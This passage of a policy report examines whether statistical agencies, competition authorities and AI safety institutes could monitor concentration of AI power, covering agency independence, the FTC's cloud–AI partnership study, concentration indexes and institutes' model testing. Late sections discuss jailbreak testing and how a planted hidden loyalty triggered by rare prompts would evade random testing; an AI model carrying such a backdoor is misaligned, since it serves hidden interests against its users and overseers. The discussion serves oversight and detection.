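Publishing ranges is more promising. The Census Bureau already gives an employment range for some industries whose sales it has to withhold. A monitor would seldom need an exact market share, and a range such as 60% to 80% for the largest supplier would usually be enough. The ranges would have to be wide enough to prevent rivals from estimating the share closely.

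Approved researchers can also work with the confidential records in secure research data centers. The Census Bureau checks their results for disclosure risks, including figures dominated by one company. Reports by outside researchers are exempt from the ban on noise if they state that the views are the researchers' own. A university team could therefore study concentration with methods that the bureau can no longer use in its own statistics. Access would still depend on the agency's approval, and Jarosz and colleagues note that users at smaller institutions worry about the cost.

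A legislature could make an exception letting the agency publish the shares of named companies in a few critical markets, but that would weaken the promise of confidentiality that makes companies cooperate. sdcTools warns that a company whose figures leak may refuse to answer the next survey or give inaccurate answers. It would be safer to pass a separate law requiring large AI companies to publish the data themselves and leave the statistical system unchanged.

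A survey of customers might avoid much of the problem. The agency could ask businesses which company supplies their main AI system, how long it would take to replace and what would stop working in the meantime. With many thousands of customers answering, no single respondent would dominate the totals. The law, as Wang quotes it, protects "data furnished by any particular establishment or individual", and the suppliers would not have furnished these answers. The bureau might still decline to name suppliers, because its policy is to avoid disclosing any company's operations. But it could report how many businesses depend on a single supplier they could not replace within six months, a kind of dependence Marciniak treats as one of the main dangers.

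### The dismissal at the Bureau of Labor Statistics

On August 1, 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reported weak job growth for July and cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her of manipulating the figures. Mutikani (2026), in the Reuters report *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, says that Trump had no evidence. Revisions are routine because some employers reply late. Career staff compile the estimates, and commissioners see them only once they are final. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett defended the dismissal, saying the president wanted his own people in place to make the figures more transparent and reliable.

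The commissioner's four-year term offered little protection, because the law allows the president to end it early. Trump first nominated E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, but withdrew the nomination after some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy ran BLS for a year. On August 7, 2026, the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career BLS economist, by 51 votes to 47. Hours earlier, the bureau had published its largest downward revisions since the ones that led to McEntarfer's firing.

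Mutikani reports no evidence that anyone has manipulated the data, and BLS has continued to publish bad news, including several months of job losses. The dismissal therefore seems not to have changed the figures so far. Career staff, published methods and an outcry from economists probably all helped protect them. Matsumoto told senators that career staff would approve any change of method and that the bureau would announce it in advance.

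Shortages of staff and money have done more visible damage. More than a third of senior posts at BLS were vacant at the start of 2026, after layoffs and resignations across the government. The bureau had already cut the sample for its consumer price index and stopped publishing about 350 producer price indexes. During the 43-day government shutdown in 2025, it could not collect data for October's unemployment rate, so a monthly figure was missing for the first time in its history. BLS has lacked adequate funding under both parties, so not all of this is retaliation. Heckman (2026) reports in *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* that the Census Bureau has also lost many staff and that experts expect rebuilding to take time.

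Government statisticians could also lose some of their job security. The Trump administration is moving about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy into a category that makes them easier to dismiss. Erica Groshen, a former BLS commissioner, fears that the category will include statisticians, even though they only produce figures that affect policy and don't make it.

### Greece and Argentina

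In Greece, an agency head faced prosecution for figures that the EU accepted. Andreas Georgiou, a former economist at the International Monetary Fund, took charge of the Greek statistical agency in August 2010, during the country's debt crisis. Earlier governments had repeatedly understated the deficit. That November the agency put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, up from an April estimate of 13.6%, and Eurostat published the new figure without reservations.

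Critics, including a former member of the agency's board, said that Georgiou had inflated the deficit by wrongly counting the debts of public enterprises, and that this had helped creditors justify harsher austerity. Georgiou replied that EU accounting rules required him to count them. Prosecutors pursued a charge that the figures had cost Greece €171 billion, and the courts did not drop it for good until 2019. In 2017 a court convicted Georgiou on a separate charge of sending the figures to Eurostat without the board's approval, and gave him a two-year suspended sentence.

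On that narrower point, the prosecution argued that Greek law gave the board a say in the deficit figure. But the European Statistics Code of Practice makes the head of an agency solely responsible for its methods and releases, and a board with a vote could choose a convenient figure. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Greece had denied Georgiou a fair trial, because its Supreme Court had not explained why it refused to refer a question of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice. A monitor's staff would need legal immunity for findings made in good faith, and money for lawyers, because years of litigation would harm them even if they won.

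Argentina's government took over the country's inflation statistics. In early 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index at the national statistical institute, INDEC. Officials had been pressing INDEC to name the shops it took prices from, which the law kept secret. For several years afterwards, official inflation was around 10% or less, while most private estimates were at least twice as high. The economist Alberto Cavallo collected prices from supermarket websites and found inflation nearly three times the official rate.

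Officials presented the changes as improvements to an outdated index and accused private forecasters of misleading the public. Critics pointed out that much of Argentina's debt was linked to inflation, so a lower index reduced what the government had to pay. In 2011 the government fined private consultancies for publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress then published an average of those estimates, because parliamentary immunity protected them from fines.

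The IMF could act because a treaty obliges its members to supply accurate data. In February 2013 it formally censured Argentina over its inflation and GDP figures, its first such censure of any member. The government introduced a new price index in 2014. A new president, Mauricio Macri, replaced INDEC's leadership after taking office in December 2015, and the IMF lifted the censure in November 2016. International pressure seems to have helped, but it took six years to arrive, and much of the improvement came from a change of government. No treaty obliges states to report how they use AI, so a monitor that a government had captured might not face even a late penalty.

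Outsiders detected the false inflation figures because anyone can check the prices of everyday goods such as milk. Few official claims about military AI would be as easy to check.

### What an agency could do well

Statistical agencies would be good at measuring how much businesses depend on AI suppliers, how much they spend on them, and how hard it would be to switch. They could also publish ranges for the largest suppliers' market shares and track how AI changes wages and employment. The employment figures would help show whether people are losing the leverage that comes from being needed as workers. All of this fits the agencies' existing powers and skills, and the US survey conducted every two weeks shows that they can do some of it quickly.

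National statistical agencies would be poor at naming the companies or officials who are gaining power, or at judging whether a court or a board can still restrain them. They have little access to information about secret government contracts and military deployments. An agency that began publishing verdicts on named companies would also risk losing the cooperation that makes its data useful. It would be better for a statistical agency to supply data to the monitor than to host the monitor itself. Governments could start by adding questions about suppliers to existing surveys.

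## Competition authorities and their power to demand information

A competition authority can demand contracts, emails and board papers from a named company and then publish findings about it, which a statistical agency usually cannot do. Most of its work deals with mergers, cartels and abuse of market power, but many authorities can also study a whole market without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. These market studies are the closest thing in existing law to an investigation of AI power concentration, though they cover commercial power much better than political or military power.

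### How a market study works

Guidance from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, the CMA (2026), sets out the steps:

1. The CMA's board decides to open a study and publishes a notice with its scope and timetable. The notice gives staff the legal power to demand information.
2. Staff send companies compulsory questions and requests for documents. They may also visit companies, survey customers and hire experts.
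3. Staff check the evidence against their initial concerns, and drop or change lines of inquiry that are leading nowhere.
4. The CMA usually publishes an interim report, so that companies and others can challenge it.
5. Within 12 months of the notice, it publishes a final report with its findings, its reasons and any action it proposes.

Some of the CMA's rules on evidence would suit a monitor. When a company's internal documents support its own case, the CMA gives them more weight if they predate the study. The CMA does not automatically rank statistics above documents. It can also reach conclusions without historical data or precise forecasts, which helps with a technology that has a short history.

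A market study cannot itself force a company to change, but after one the CMA can make recommendations to companies or the government, accept binding promises from companies, or open a market investigation, which can end in orders. The government has promised to respond to the CMA's recommendations within 90 days, and to accept them unless there are compelling policy reasons not to. This resembles the comply-or-explain principle for fiscal councils, and a monitor would benefit from a similar promise about its findings.

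The law allows 18 months for a market investigation, plus a possible six more, and then up to ten months to put remedies in place. With a 12-month study beforehand, the process could take 46 months. The CMA accepts in its *Update on our approach to market interventions* (2026) that even three years is too long in nearly all cases. The UK government has proposed a single review lasting at most 24 months including remedies, with a possible six-month extension, according to Linklaters' *Government proposes amends to UK competition regime*. The CMA strongly supports the change.

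### Legal powers in Britain, the United States, the EU and Germany

| Tool | Legal basis | Compulsory questions? | Deadline | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK market review | Enterprise Act 2002, section 5 | No | None | Advice, recommendations or a market investigation |
| UK market study | Enterprise Act 2002, sections 5 and 130A | Yes | 12 months | The same |
| US section 6(b) study | Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes | None | A report |
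| EU sector inquiry | Regulation 1/2003, Article 17 | Yes | None | A report; separate cases against companies |
| German sector inquiry | Competition Act, section 32e | Yes | 18 months (a target) | A report; since 2023, orders to companies, with break-up as a last resort |

Germany's law has the strongest consequences because the country's competition authority can now act on a serious and lasting failure of competition without proving that any company broke the law. The UK market review is the weakest tool for a monitor because companies answer voluntarily and the CMA may give its conclusions to the government without publishing them.

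Penalties for refusing to answer also vary. Britain and the EU can fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover. The US statute sets a penalty of $100 a day, before adjustment for inflation, though a court can also order the company to comply. Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2026) reports that the CMA first used its new fining powers in February 2026, when it fined Euro Car Parks £473,000 for failing to respond to a demand for information. That was a consumer protection case, so it is only indirect evidence of how the CMA would treat an AI company that refused to answer questions in a market study.

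The US power is the best suited to repeated monitoring. Most market studies are one-off projects, but section 6(b) lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) require "annual or special" reports on a company's business, management and relations with other companies, even when it is not pursuing a law enforcement case. The FTC has used the power to study the tobacco industry for decades, so it could in principle ask the same AI companies the same questions every year. One obstacle is that the FTC needs clearance from the White House budget office to send identical questions to ten or more companies, which gives it a reason to keep its studies small.

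Section 6(b) studies have also continued after control of the FTC changed parties. Under a Republican chair in 2020, the FTC began a study of acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had completed without first reporting them to the antitrust agencies. The FTC published the study under a Democratic chair in 2021, by a vote of five to none. The study found 616 such transactions over about a decade.

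### Studies of foundation models and AI partnerships

The CMA began reviewing foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt for many uses, in May 2023. It chose a market review, which gave it no power to compel companies to hand over information such as their contracts with each other. Its first report, that September, proposed principles for keeping the market open, such as access to key inputs and a choice of suppliers. The CMA was more concerned in its April 2024 update. It identified more than 90 partnerships and investments involving Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, and warned that these companies could use their control of chips, data and distribution to protect their positions.

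The CMA then tried merger law, which does give it compulsory powers. In December 2023, after OpenAI's board had dismissed and reinstated its chief executive, the CMA asked for comments on whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger. It took until March 2025 to decide that the partnership did not. British law distinguishes "material influence" over a company from actual control of its policy. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had held material influence over OpenAI since 2019 and had not since gained control, so there was no new merger to review. It did not conclude that the partnership was harmless. The finding of material influence is what matters most for a monitor, but under merger law the CMA used it only to decide whether it could investigate.

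The CMA also closed inquiries into Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, and into Microsoft's deal with the developer Inflection. It decided that the Inflection deal counted as a merger, even though Microsoft had only hired most of the staff and licensed the technology. But it found that the deal did little harm to competition.

The most revealing study so far is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over their partnership agreements, along with documents on the reasons for the deals, their practical effects and their likely impact on competition. The companies supplied material until September, and FTC staff published the report the following January. Press coverage had already put the investments at $13.75 billion by Microsoft in OpenAI, $8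 billion by Amazon in Anthropic and $2.55 billion by Google in Anthropic. Staff found much that the coverage had missed:

| Subject | Already public | What the orders revealed | What stayed confidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Developers had promised to spend billions on their investors' clouds | Several companies may have seen the investment and the spending as linked, though one had publicly called them separate | Which companies; many of the terms |
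| Influence | Microsoft had held an observer seat on OpenAI's board | At least one cloud company had a right to advance notice of important decisions | Which company; what kind of decisions |
| Releases | Cloud companies sold their partners' models | At least one developer could not release a new model itself before its partner's cloud had it | Which developer |
| Business secrets | The partners worked together on chips and software | One cloud company saw weekly revenue data; at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs | Names and figures |
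| Scarce computing | Chips were in short supply | In 2023 one cloud company could not serve a growing number of startups | Which company; the discounts that large customers received |

The documents also revealed motives that the companies probably would not have volunteered. One cloud company reasoned that if its partner ran out of money, it could recover its costs by selling the computing capacity to others or using it itself. Another document described the risk of cloud companies "cloning" their partners' research. A partnership that looks like a simple investment could therefore make a developer dependent on its investor and help the investor compete with it.

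FTC staff had to combine or anonymize the findings to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, and they blacked out many passages. Readers therefore know that at least one developer gave up control over the timing of its releases, but not whether it was OpenAI or Anthropic. Statistical agencies withhold figures on dominant companies for similar reasons. The loss is greater here because a monitor could not tell from two successive reports of this kind whether a particular company was gaining influence.

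The FTC's commissioners disagreed about what the evidence could support. Lina Khan, then the chair, said the report showed how such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive startups of key inputs, according to an FTC press release. Commissioner Andrew Ferguson voted to publish the findings but objected to a section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, which another Republican commissioner joined, Ferguson (2025) argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions, and told readers to skip that section or treat it with great skepticism. He had a point, since the staff wrote that judging the effect on competition was beyond the scope of the study. But the whole commission wanted the facts published, which suggests that a monitor would attract less opposition if it kept findings separate from forecasts.

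The study was also soon out of date. In November 2024, after the companies had finished answering, Amazon invested another $4 billion in Anthropic and became its main supplier of computing power for training. An authority would have to repeat such a study to find out whether the companies' dependence on each other is growing.

Authorities elsewhere have examined the same subject. France's authority published an opinion on generative AI in June 2024, and Korea's published a study that December. Japan's authority released version 1.0 of a report in June 2025 and planned to update it as the market changed, which is closer to what a monitor would do. The European Commission considered whether it could review Microsoft's stake in OpenAI as a merger and decided in 2024 that it could not, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control.

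Cloud computing has received the most thorough treatment. The British inquiry began as a market study in 2022 and became a market investigation, which ended in 2025 with adverse findings. But the CMA recommended leaving any remedies to its newer powers over large digital companies, and Paul, Weiss' *UK CMA updates and consolidates guidance on its wide-reaching markets regime* notes that using those powers requires another investigation. After three years, the inquiry had produced a detailed public account of the market but no order to any company. That would be a poor result for a regulator, but the account might be enough for a monitor. In November 2025 the European Commission opened its own investigations into whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should come under the EU's rules for the largest digital platforms.

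### The Herfindahl–Hirschman Index

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares of all the companies in a market:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

With shares in percentages, the index runs from nearly 0, for a market of many tiny companies, to 10,000 for a monopoly. Squaring the shares gives large companies extra weight. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia has 83% of AI chip sales, which alone contributes 83² = 6,889 points. The remaining 17% would add 289 points if one rival held it all, but only 17 points if 17 rivals had 1% each. The index must therefore lie between 6,889 and 7,178, so a monitor could publish a useful figure without knowing any rival's share. Under American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800.

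The HHI treats companies as independent unless they merge, and AI companies have often formed partnerships instead of merging. Suppose four developers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of a market, so the HHI is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A cloud company owns the developer with 20% and then buys a stake in the one with 30%. The HHI stays at 3,000 however large the stake is, unless the authority decides to count the two developers as one company.

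The economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop proposed a modified index in 2000 that takes account of partial ownership. It depends on what share of the second developer's profits the cloud company receives, and on whether it controls the developer's decisions. For the example above, it gives these results:

| Link between the cloud company and the second developer | Calculation | Modified index |
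|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 30% of profits, no control | 3,000 + 0.3 × 20 × 30 | 3,180 |
| Full ownership | 3,000 + 2 × 20 × 30 | 4,200 |
| 30% of profits, full control | 3,000 + 0.3 × 20 × 30 + (1 ÷ 0.3) × 20 × 30 | 5,180 |

Control combined with a small stake scores worse on the modified index than outright ownership. A cloud company that controls the second developer but receives only 30% of its profits has a reason to sacrifice those profits to benefit the developer it owns outright. Real partnerships are harder to score, because advance notice or a say in strategy gives an investor some influence without full control. A monitor would need the profit shares and control rights to calculate the index, and these are among the terms the FTC could demand but mostly could not publish.

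Even a modified index would miss other kinds of power. If four developers all rented computing from one cloud company, the HHI would be 3,000 for models but 10,000 for computing. If a developer reserves its strongest model for a few customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos 5, market shares may not change. The index also leaves out the power of armies and ministries, because they have no market shares.

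### The change of chair in Britain

According to Menon (2026), in *Doug Gurr to be named chair of UK's CMA*, ministers ousted the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, in January 2025 while pressing the authority to prioritize economic growth. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *Confirmation of CMA permanent Chair highlights the political tightrope*, says only that the government is widely believed to have forced him to resign. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, became interim chair.

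Members of Parliament questioned Gurr in February 2026, before the permanent appointment. openDemocracy's *Nothing to see here* reports that the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, saw a possible conflict of interest in Gurr's past at Amazon. The committee approved the appointment with reservations, and the government confirmed Gurr for five years. City AM's *Former Amazon boss to keep CMA chair* reports that the business secretary, Peter Kyle, said the choice would signal that companies could "grow and invest with confidence" in Britain. A chair who knows that ministers removed the last one for being too slow to support growth has a reason to avoid upsetting them. Still, a government is entitled to want growth, and someone who has run a large technology company may understand the industry better than most regulators do.

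It is much less clear that the change affected decisions about AI. The timing looks suspicious, because the CMA dropped the Microsoft–OpenAI case about six weeks later, but it had already closed its inquiries into Anthropic's partnerships under Bokkerink, and the European Commission had reached a similar conclusion about Microsoft and OpenAI in 2024. The cloud investigation is also evidence against such an effect, since it ended in adverse findings about a market that Amazon and Microsoft lead, while a former Amazon executive was chairing the CMA.

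One reason may be that the chair did not decide that case. Market investigations are decided by groups of independent panel members, who must by law act independently of the CMA's board. The government now plans to abolish these panels, which have been part of British competition law since 1948, and give their work to committees of the board, according to Paul, Weiss' *UK government consults on sweeping reforms to the mergers and markets regimes*. Ministers would also gain a formal role in more of the CMA's guidance. The CMA argues that the new model would make decisions more accountable while keeping them independent of government. Another law firm, Osborne Clarke, expects in *Competition, antitrust and trade* that government policy will have more influence. If ministers can replace the chair and the board takes over the decisions, the CMA will be less protected from government pressure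 over findings ministers dislike.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Since 1914, US law had allowed a president to remove an FTC commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of these. NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the only reason she received was that her staying at the FTC would be inconsistent with the administration's priorities. A lower court ordered her reinstatement, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent about a president's attempt to fire another FTC commissioner.

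On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three and overruled the precedent. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so anyone who exercises that power must answer to the president and therefore be removable at will. In the majority's view, the FTC exercises executive power when it issues rules, judges cases and sues companies. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that the Constitution does not mention removal and that independent agencies had existed since 1887. She also objected that the majority had not justified an exception for the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection in a separate ruling the same day.

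The FTC keeps its legal powers, including section 6(b), but the president can now dismiss its commissioners at will. A president could therefore remove commissioners who vote for an unwelcome study. Their earlier protection against dismissal would have scored well on Gilardi's index of formal independence, but a high score means little if a court can strike down the law behind it.

The ruling also makes it harder to design a new American monitor with both compulsory powers and secure leadership. The Court did not fully define executive power, but it held that an agency exercises such power when it carries out a law "against private parties". Ordering companies to hand over documents might count. A body that used only voluntary and public information would have a better claim to protection, though the Court left little of the precedent that used to support such claims. According to the Congressional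 Research Service, Congress could still require a quorum of commissioners before an agency acts, or a supermajority to approve decisions. But such rules make it easier to block a study than to protect one, because a president could leave seats empty.

### Markets and political power

Critics of a wider role for competition authorities say the authorities' job is to keep markets working, and that political power is a separate problem. British law supports this view, since an authority conducting a market study must consider whether something harms consumers. Consumers might have no complaint about an AI company that offered excellent models at falling prices, even if officials, courts and newspapers came to depend on it.

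Some argue that American antitrust law has always had a political purpose. In the debate over the Sherman Act of 1890, Senator John Sherman compared monopolists to kings. But from the 1970s American courts largely adopted the view, championed by the legal scholar Robert Bork, that antitrust law should protect consumers and leave other goals to other laws. Supporters of this standard argue that it limits officials' discretion. If an authority could act against companies for having too much influence, a government could use that power to punish companies that supported the opposition. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked a Federal Trade Commission demand for documents from Media Matters, a nonprofit that had criticized Elon Musk's social network X, after finding that the demand was probably retaliation.

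A more modest reply is that some of the same evidence is useful for judging both competition and political power, even if the purposes differ. This includes who can delay a model's release, who sits on a developer's board and who could cut off its computing power. The CMA may also consider how government regulation and purchasing shape a market, which would allow it to study a ministry's dependence on one AI supplier. An authority can establish these facts without deciding whether anyone has too much political influence.

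This argument does not extend to the state's own power. No competition authority can investigate whose orders a military AI system follows. In Britain, the minister can intervene in a market investigation that raises national security issues, and can choose to judge those issues personally while the CMA considers only competition. The first questions about AI that a government would reserve for itself might be those that matter most to a monitor.

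Competition authorities would be best used to collect commercial evidence for a separate monitor to interpret. An authority could send the same questions each year to the largest AI developers, cloud companies and chipmakers. To let it publish findings that name companies, legislatures would have to decide in advance that certain facts are not trade secrets, such as ownership stakes above a set size, board rights, and whether a contract is exclusive. The companies could keep their prices and technical details confidential, while the public would learn which rights each developer had given up, and to whom.

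## National AI safety institutes and the EU AI Office

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone hack a hospital or make a biological weapon. Their staff can examine a model directly, often before its public release, which statisticians and competition officials are not equipped to do. But most institutes need a developer's consent to see a model, and all answer to a government or, in the EU's case, the European Commission. They therefore depend on developers and governments, both of which a monitor of AI power concentration would have to watch.

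### How an institute tests a model

An institute first signs an agreement with a developer. The US center signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. A change of government can therefore alter the terms of testing without a new law.

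The developer then gives the institute's researchers access to the model. They set it tasks of increasing difficulty and try to get around its safeguards. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes testing before and after release, with the results going to the developer so it can fix weaknesses. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has reportedly found dozens of vulnerabilities in unreleased models this way (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*).

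Some of the results become public. AISI's trends report, now published regularly, showed that the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the trends report is not meant to make policy recommendations.

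Institutes also advise ministers, who may pass the advice on. In September 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that the length of hacking tasks that frontier models can reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models were well ahead of that trend. The figures in his *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026) came from AISI's tests.

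### From safety to security

Britain founded its institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that developers' own research had no common standard, and that only governments could run tests that require very sensitive national security knowledge. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. *UK AI Security Institute established*, from the British defence industry association ADS, reported that the institute gained a team on criminal misuse, working with the Home Office, and that the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sims reported in the magazine *Security Matters* that it would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory.

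The US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the same change of terminology as in the Census Bureau's survey. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new term as part of an effort to improve AI's image.

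The shift toward security has given the institutes partners with classified knowledge of weapons and hacking, and a purpose that parties of the left and right can support. But the institutes now work closely with defense and law enforcement agencies, which is a drawback for a monitor that would need to examine those agencies' own use of AI.

The institutes' international network has changed in a similar way. Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Members have run joint tests of models in several languages and of AI agents. The network helps institutes agree on methods, but it has no authority to inspect a member or make a company cooperate.

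### Five bodies compared

| Body | Legal basis | Budget and staff | Access to models | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own; part of a government department | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Voluntary | Regular reports, with no legal guarantee |
| US CAISSI | None of its own; part of the Commerce Department | $10 million a year; small staff | Voluntary | Guidance continues; reports on model safety had stopped by August 2026 |
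| EU AI Office | AI Act; part of the European Commission | Commission's budget; about 125 staff in 2025 | Compulsory for general-purpose models on the EU market | Allowed, but trade secrets are protected |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | None of its own; part of a public IT agency | Public funds; about 30 staff in 2025 | Voluntary | Mostly guides to testing |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | AI Basic Act; part of a public research institute | Public funds; about 30 staff planned at its launch | Voluntary | Research and testing methods |

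*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) puts the American budget at about one-eighth of the British one. Britain's 2026 Budget also provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defenses and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but AISI will get only part of that. AISI had just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 (AI Security Institute, *Fourth progress report*) and has more than tripled in size since then. It grew while paying less than the private sector, which suggests that a government monitor could hire skilled people if the work were interesting enough.

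A small budget can also make an institute depend on companies for skills. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the data company Scale AI published a test of models' knowledge of dangerous chemistry, the first from its partnership with CAISSI. Meta, which develops its own models, bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025. A monitor would have to disclose such a connection, even though it doesn't make the test unreliable.

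Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis but no power over companies. The science minister can investigate developers, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000.

### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Commission has the power to enforce these duties and entrusts that work to the AI Office.

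| Duty or power | Articles | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers must document their models; for models with systemic risk, they must also test them, reduce risks and report serious incidents | 53 and 55 | In force since August 2, 2025; developers have until August 2, 2027 for models released before that date |
| Demand documents and information | 91 | In force since August 2, 2026 |
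| Evaluate a model, including through its source code, or appoint outside experts to do so | 92 | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Require a developer to reduce risks, or restrict or withdraw a model | 93 | In force since August 2, 2026 |
| Fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 101 | In force since August 2, 2026 |

The maximum fine is three times the EU's maximum for refusing to answer a competition inquiry, and it also applies to refusing access to a model. But the office can evaluate a model only to investigate systemic risks or when documents have not shown whether the developer is complying. In December 2026 these powers were only four months old, too new to judge how firmly the Commission will use them.

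AISI has none of these powers. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. But AISI has had years of access to unreleased models, while the EU office is only starting to use its right to such access. Which arrangement would reveal more depends on whether developers keep cooperating, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI's access has been under threat.

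### Power questions that suit the institutes' skills

An institute could measure the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release. If a company uses a model for *t* months before releasing it, and AISI's five-month doubling holds, the company's best model will be able to complete hacking tasks about 2^(*t*/5) times as long as the best public model can. That is 1.5 times as long for a three-month delay, 2.3 times for six months and 5.3 times for a year. This rough calculation assumes that the company's models follow the average trend and that no competitor releases something better in the meantime. An institute could improve on it by publishing each model's scores and the dates when internal use and public access began.

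Developers submit models for testing mainly because they plan to release them, so a company that kept its strongest model for its own research might never show it to an institute. The UK committee lists weak controls on internal use among ten gaps in the country's AI safety framework. EU law has a gap too, because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. A developer could argue that this exclusion covers a model it uses only to design the next one, and such a model might give it a larger advantage over competitors than any product would.

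Institutes could also look for hidden loyalties of the kind Forethought describes. Random testing is unlikely to be enough. Suppose a loyalty affects one prompt in a million. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 random tests is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

Testers would have a better chance of finding a planted loyalty if they tried likely triggers, such as the names of executives and officials, and compared a model's answers to prompts that differ only in who benefits. Access to the training data would improve their chances further, because the data might contain traces of the loyalty. EU law would let the AI Office request access to source code and other technical means of examining a model. Voluntary agreements could provide the same access, but a company whose leaders had planted the loyalty would have strong reason to refuse.

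The American mandate treats this risk as foreign. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* tells the center to look for "backdoors and other covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. That part of the mandate does not mention American systems, although the center does test their capabilities. Its staff presumably have the skills to examine American models in the same way, but they have no clear instructions to do so.

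Institutes are also well suited to studying unequal access to dangerous capabilities, since they know what a restricted model can do. An American executive order of June 2026, described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), makes the question more urgent. Under the order, the government uses a secret test to classify models by their hacking ability. It then asks participating developers to give it any model above a threshold for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get it. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it, and there are no public criteria for choosing the partners.

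The federation proposes that federally funded research centers check the assessments and that NIST publish criteria for partners. These centers take no money from AI developers, so they would have no stake in the result. But the Defense Department sponsors several of them, so they would be a better check on companies than on the government.

There are good reasons to restrict access to a model that can find security flaws in hospitals or banks. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee in November 2026 that developers should "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors" (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). An institute can judge whether such a restriction makes an attack less likely, but a monitor would also have to ask whether the list of good actors favors the government's allies.

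### What lies outside their mandates

No institute in the table has the job of tracking who owns AI companies, what terms they agree with cloud providers or how much a ministry depends on one supplier. Model testers also lack the special skill in these matters that competition authorities have.

Government misuse of AI is a more serious omission, because few other bodies have the technical skill to detect it. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military, defense or national security purposes, so the AI Office could not use it to ask whose orders a member state's military drones follow. None of the UK committee's ten gaps concerns the government's own use of AI. CAISI's mandate includes protecting American technology from "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad and ensuring US dominance of international standards, which would make it awkward for CAISI to report that American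 companies or agencies had become too powerful.

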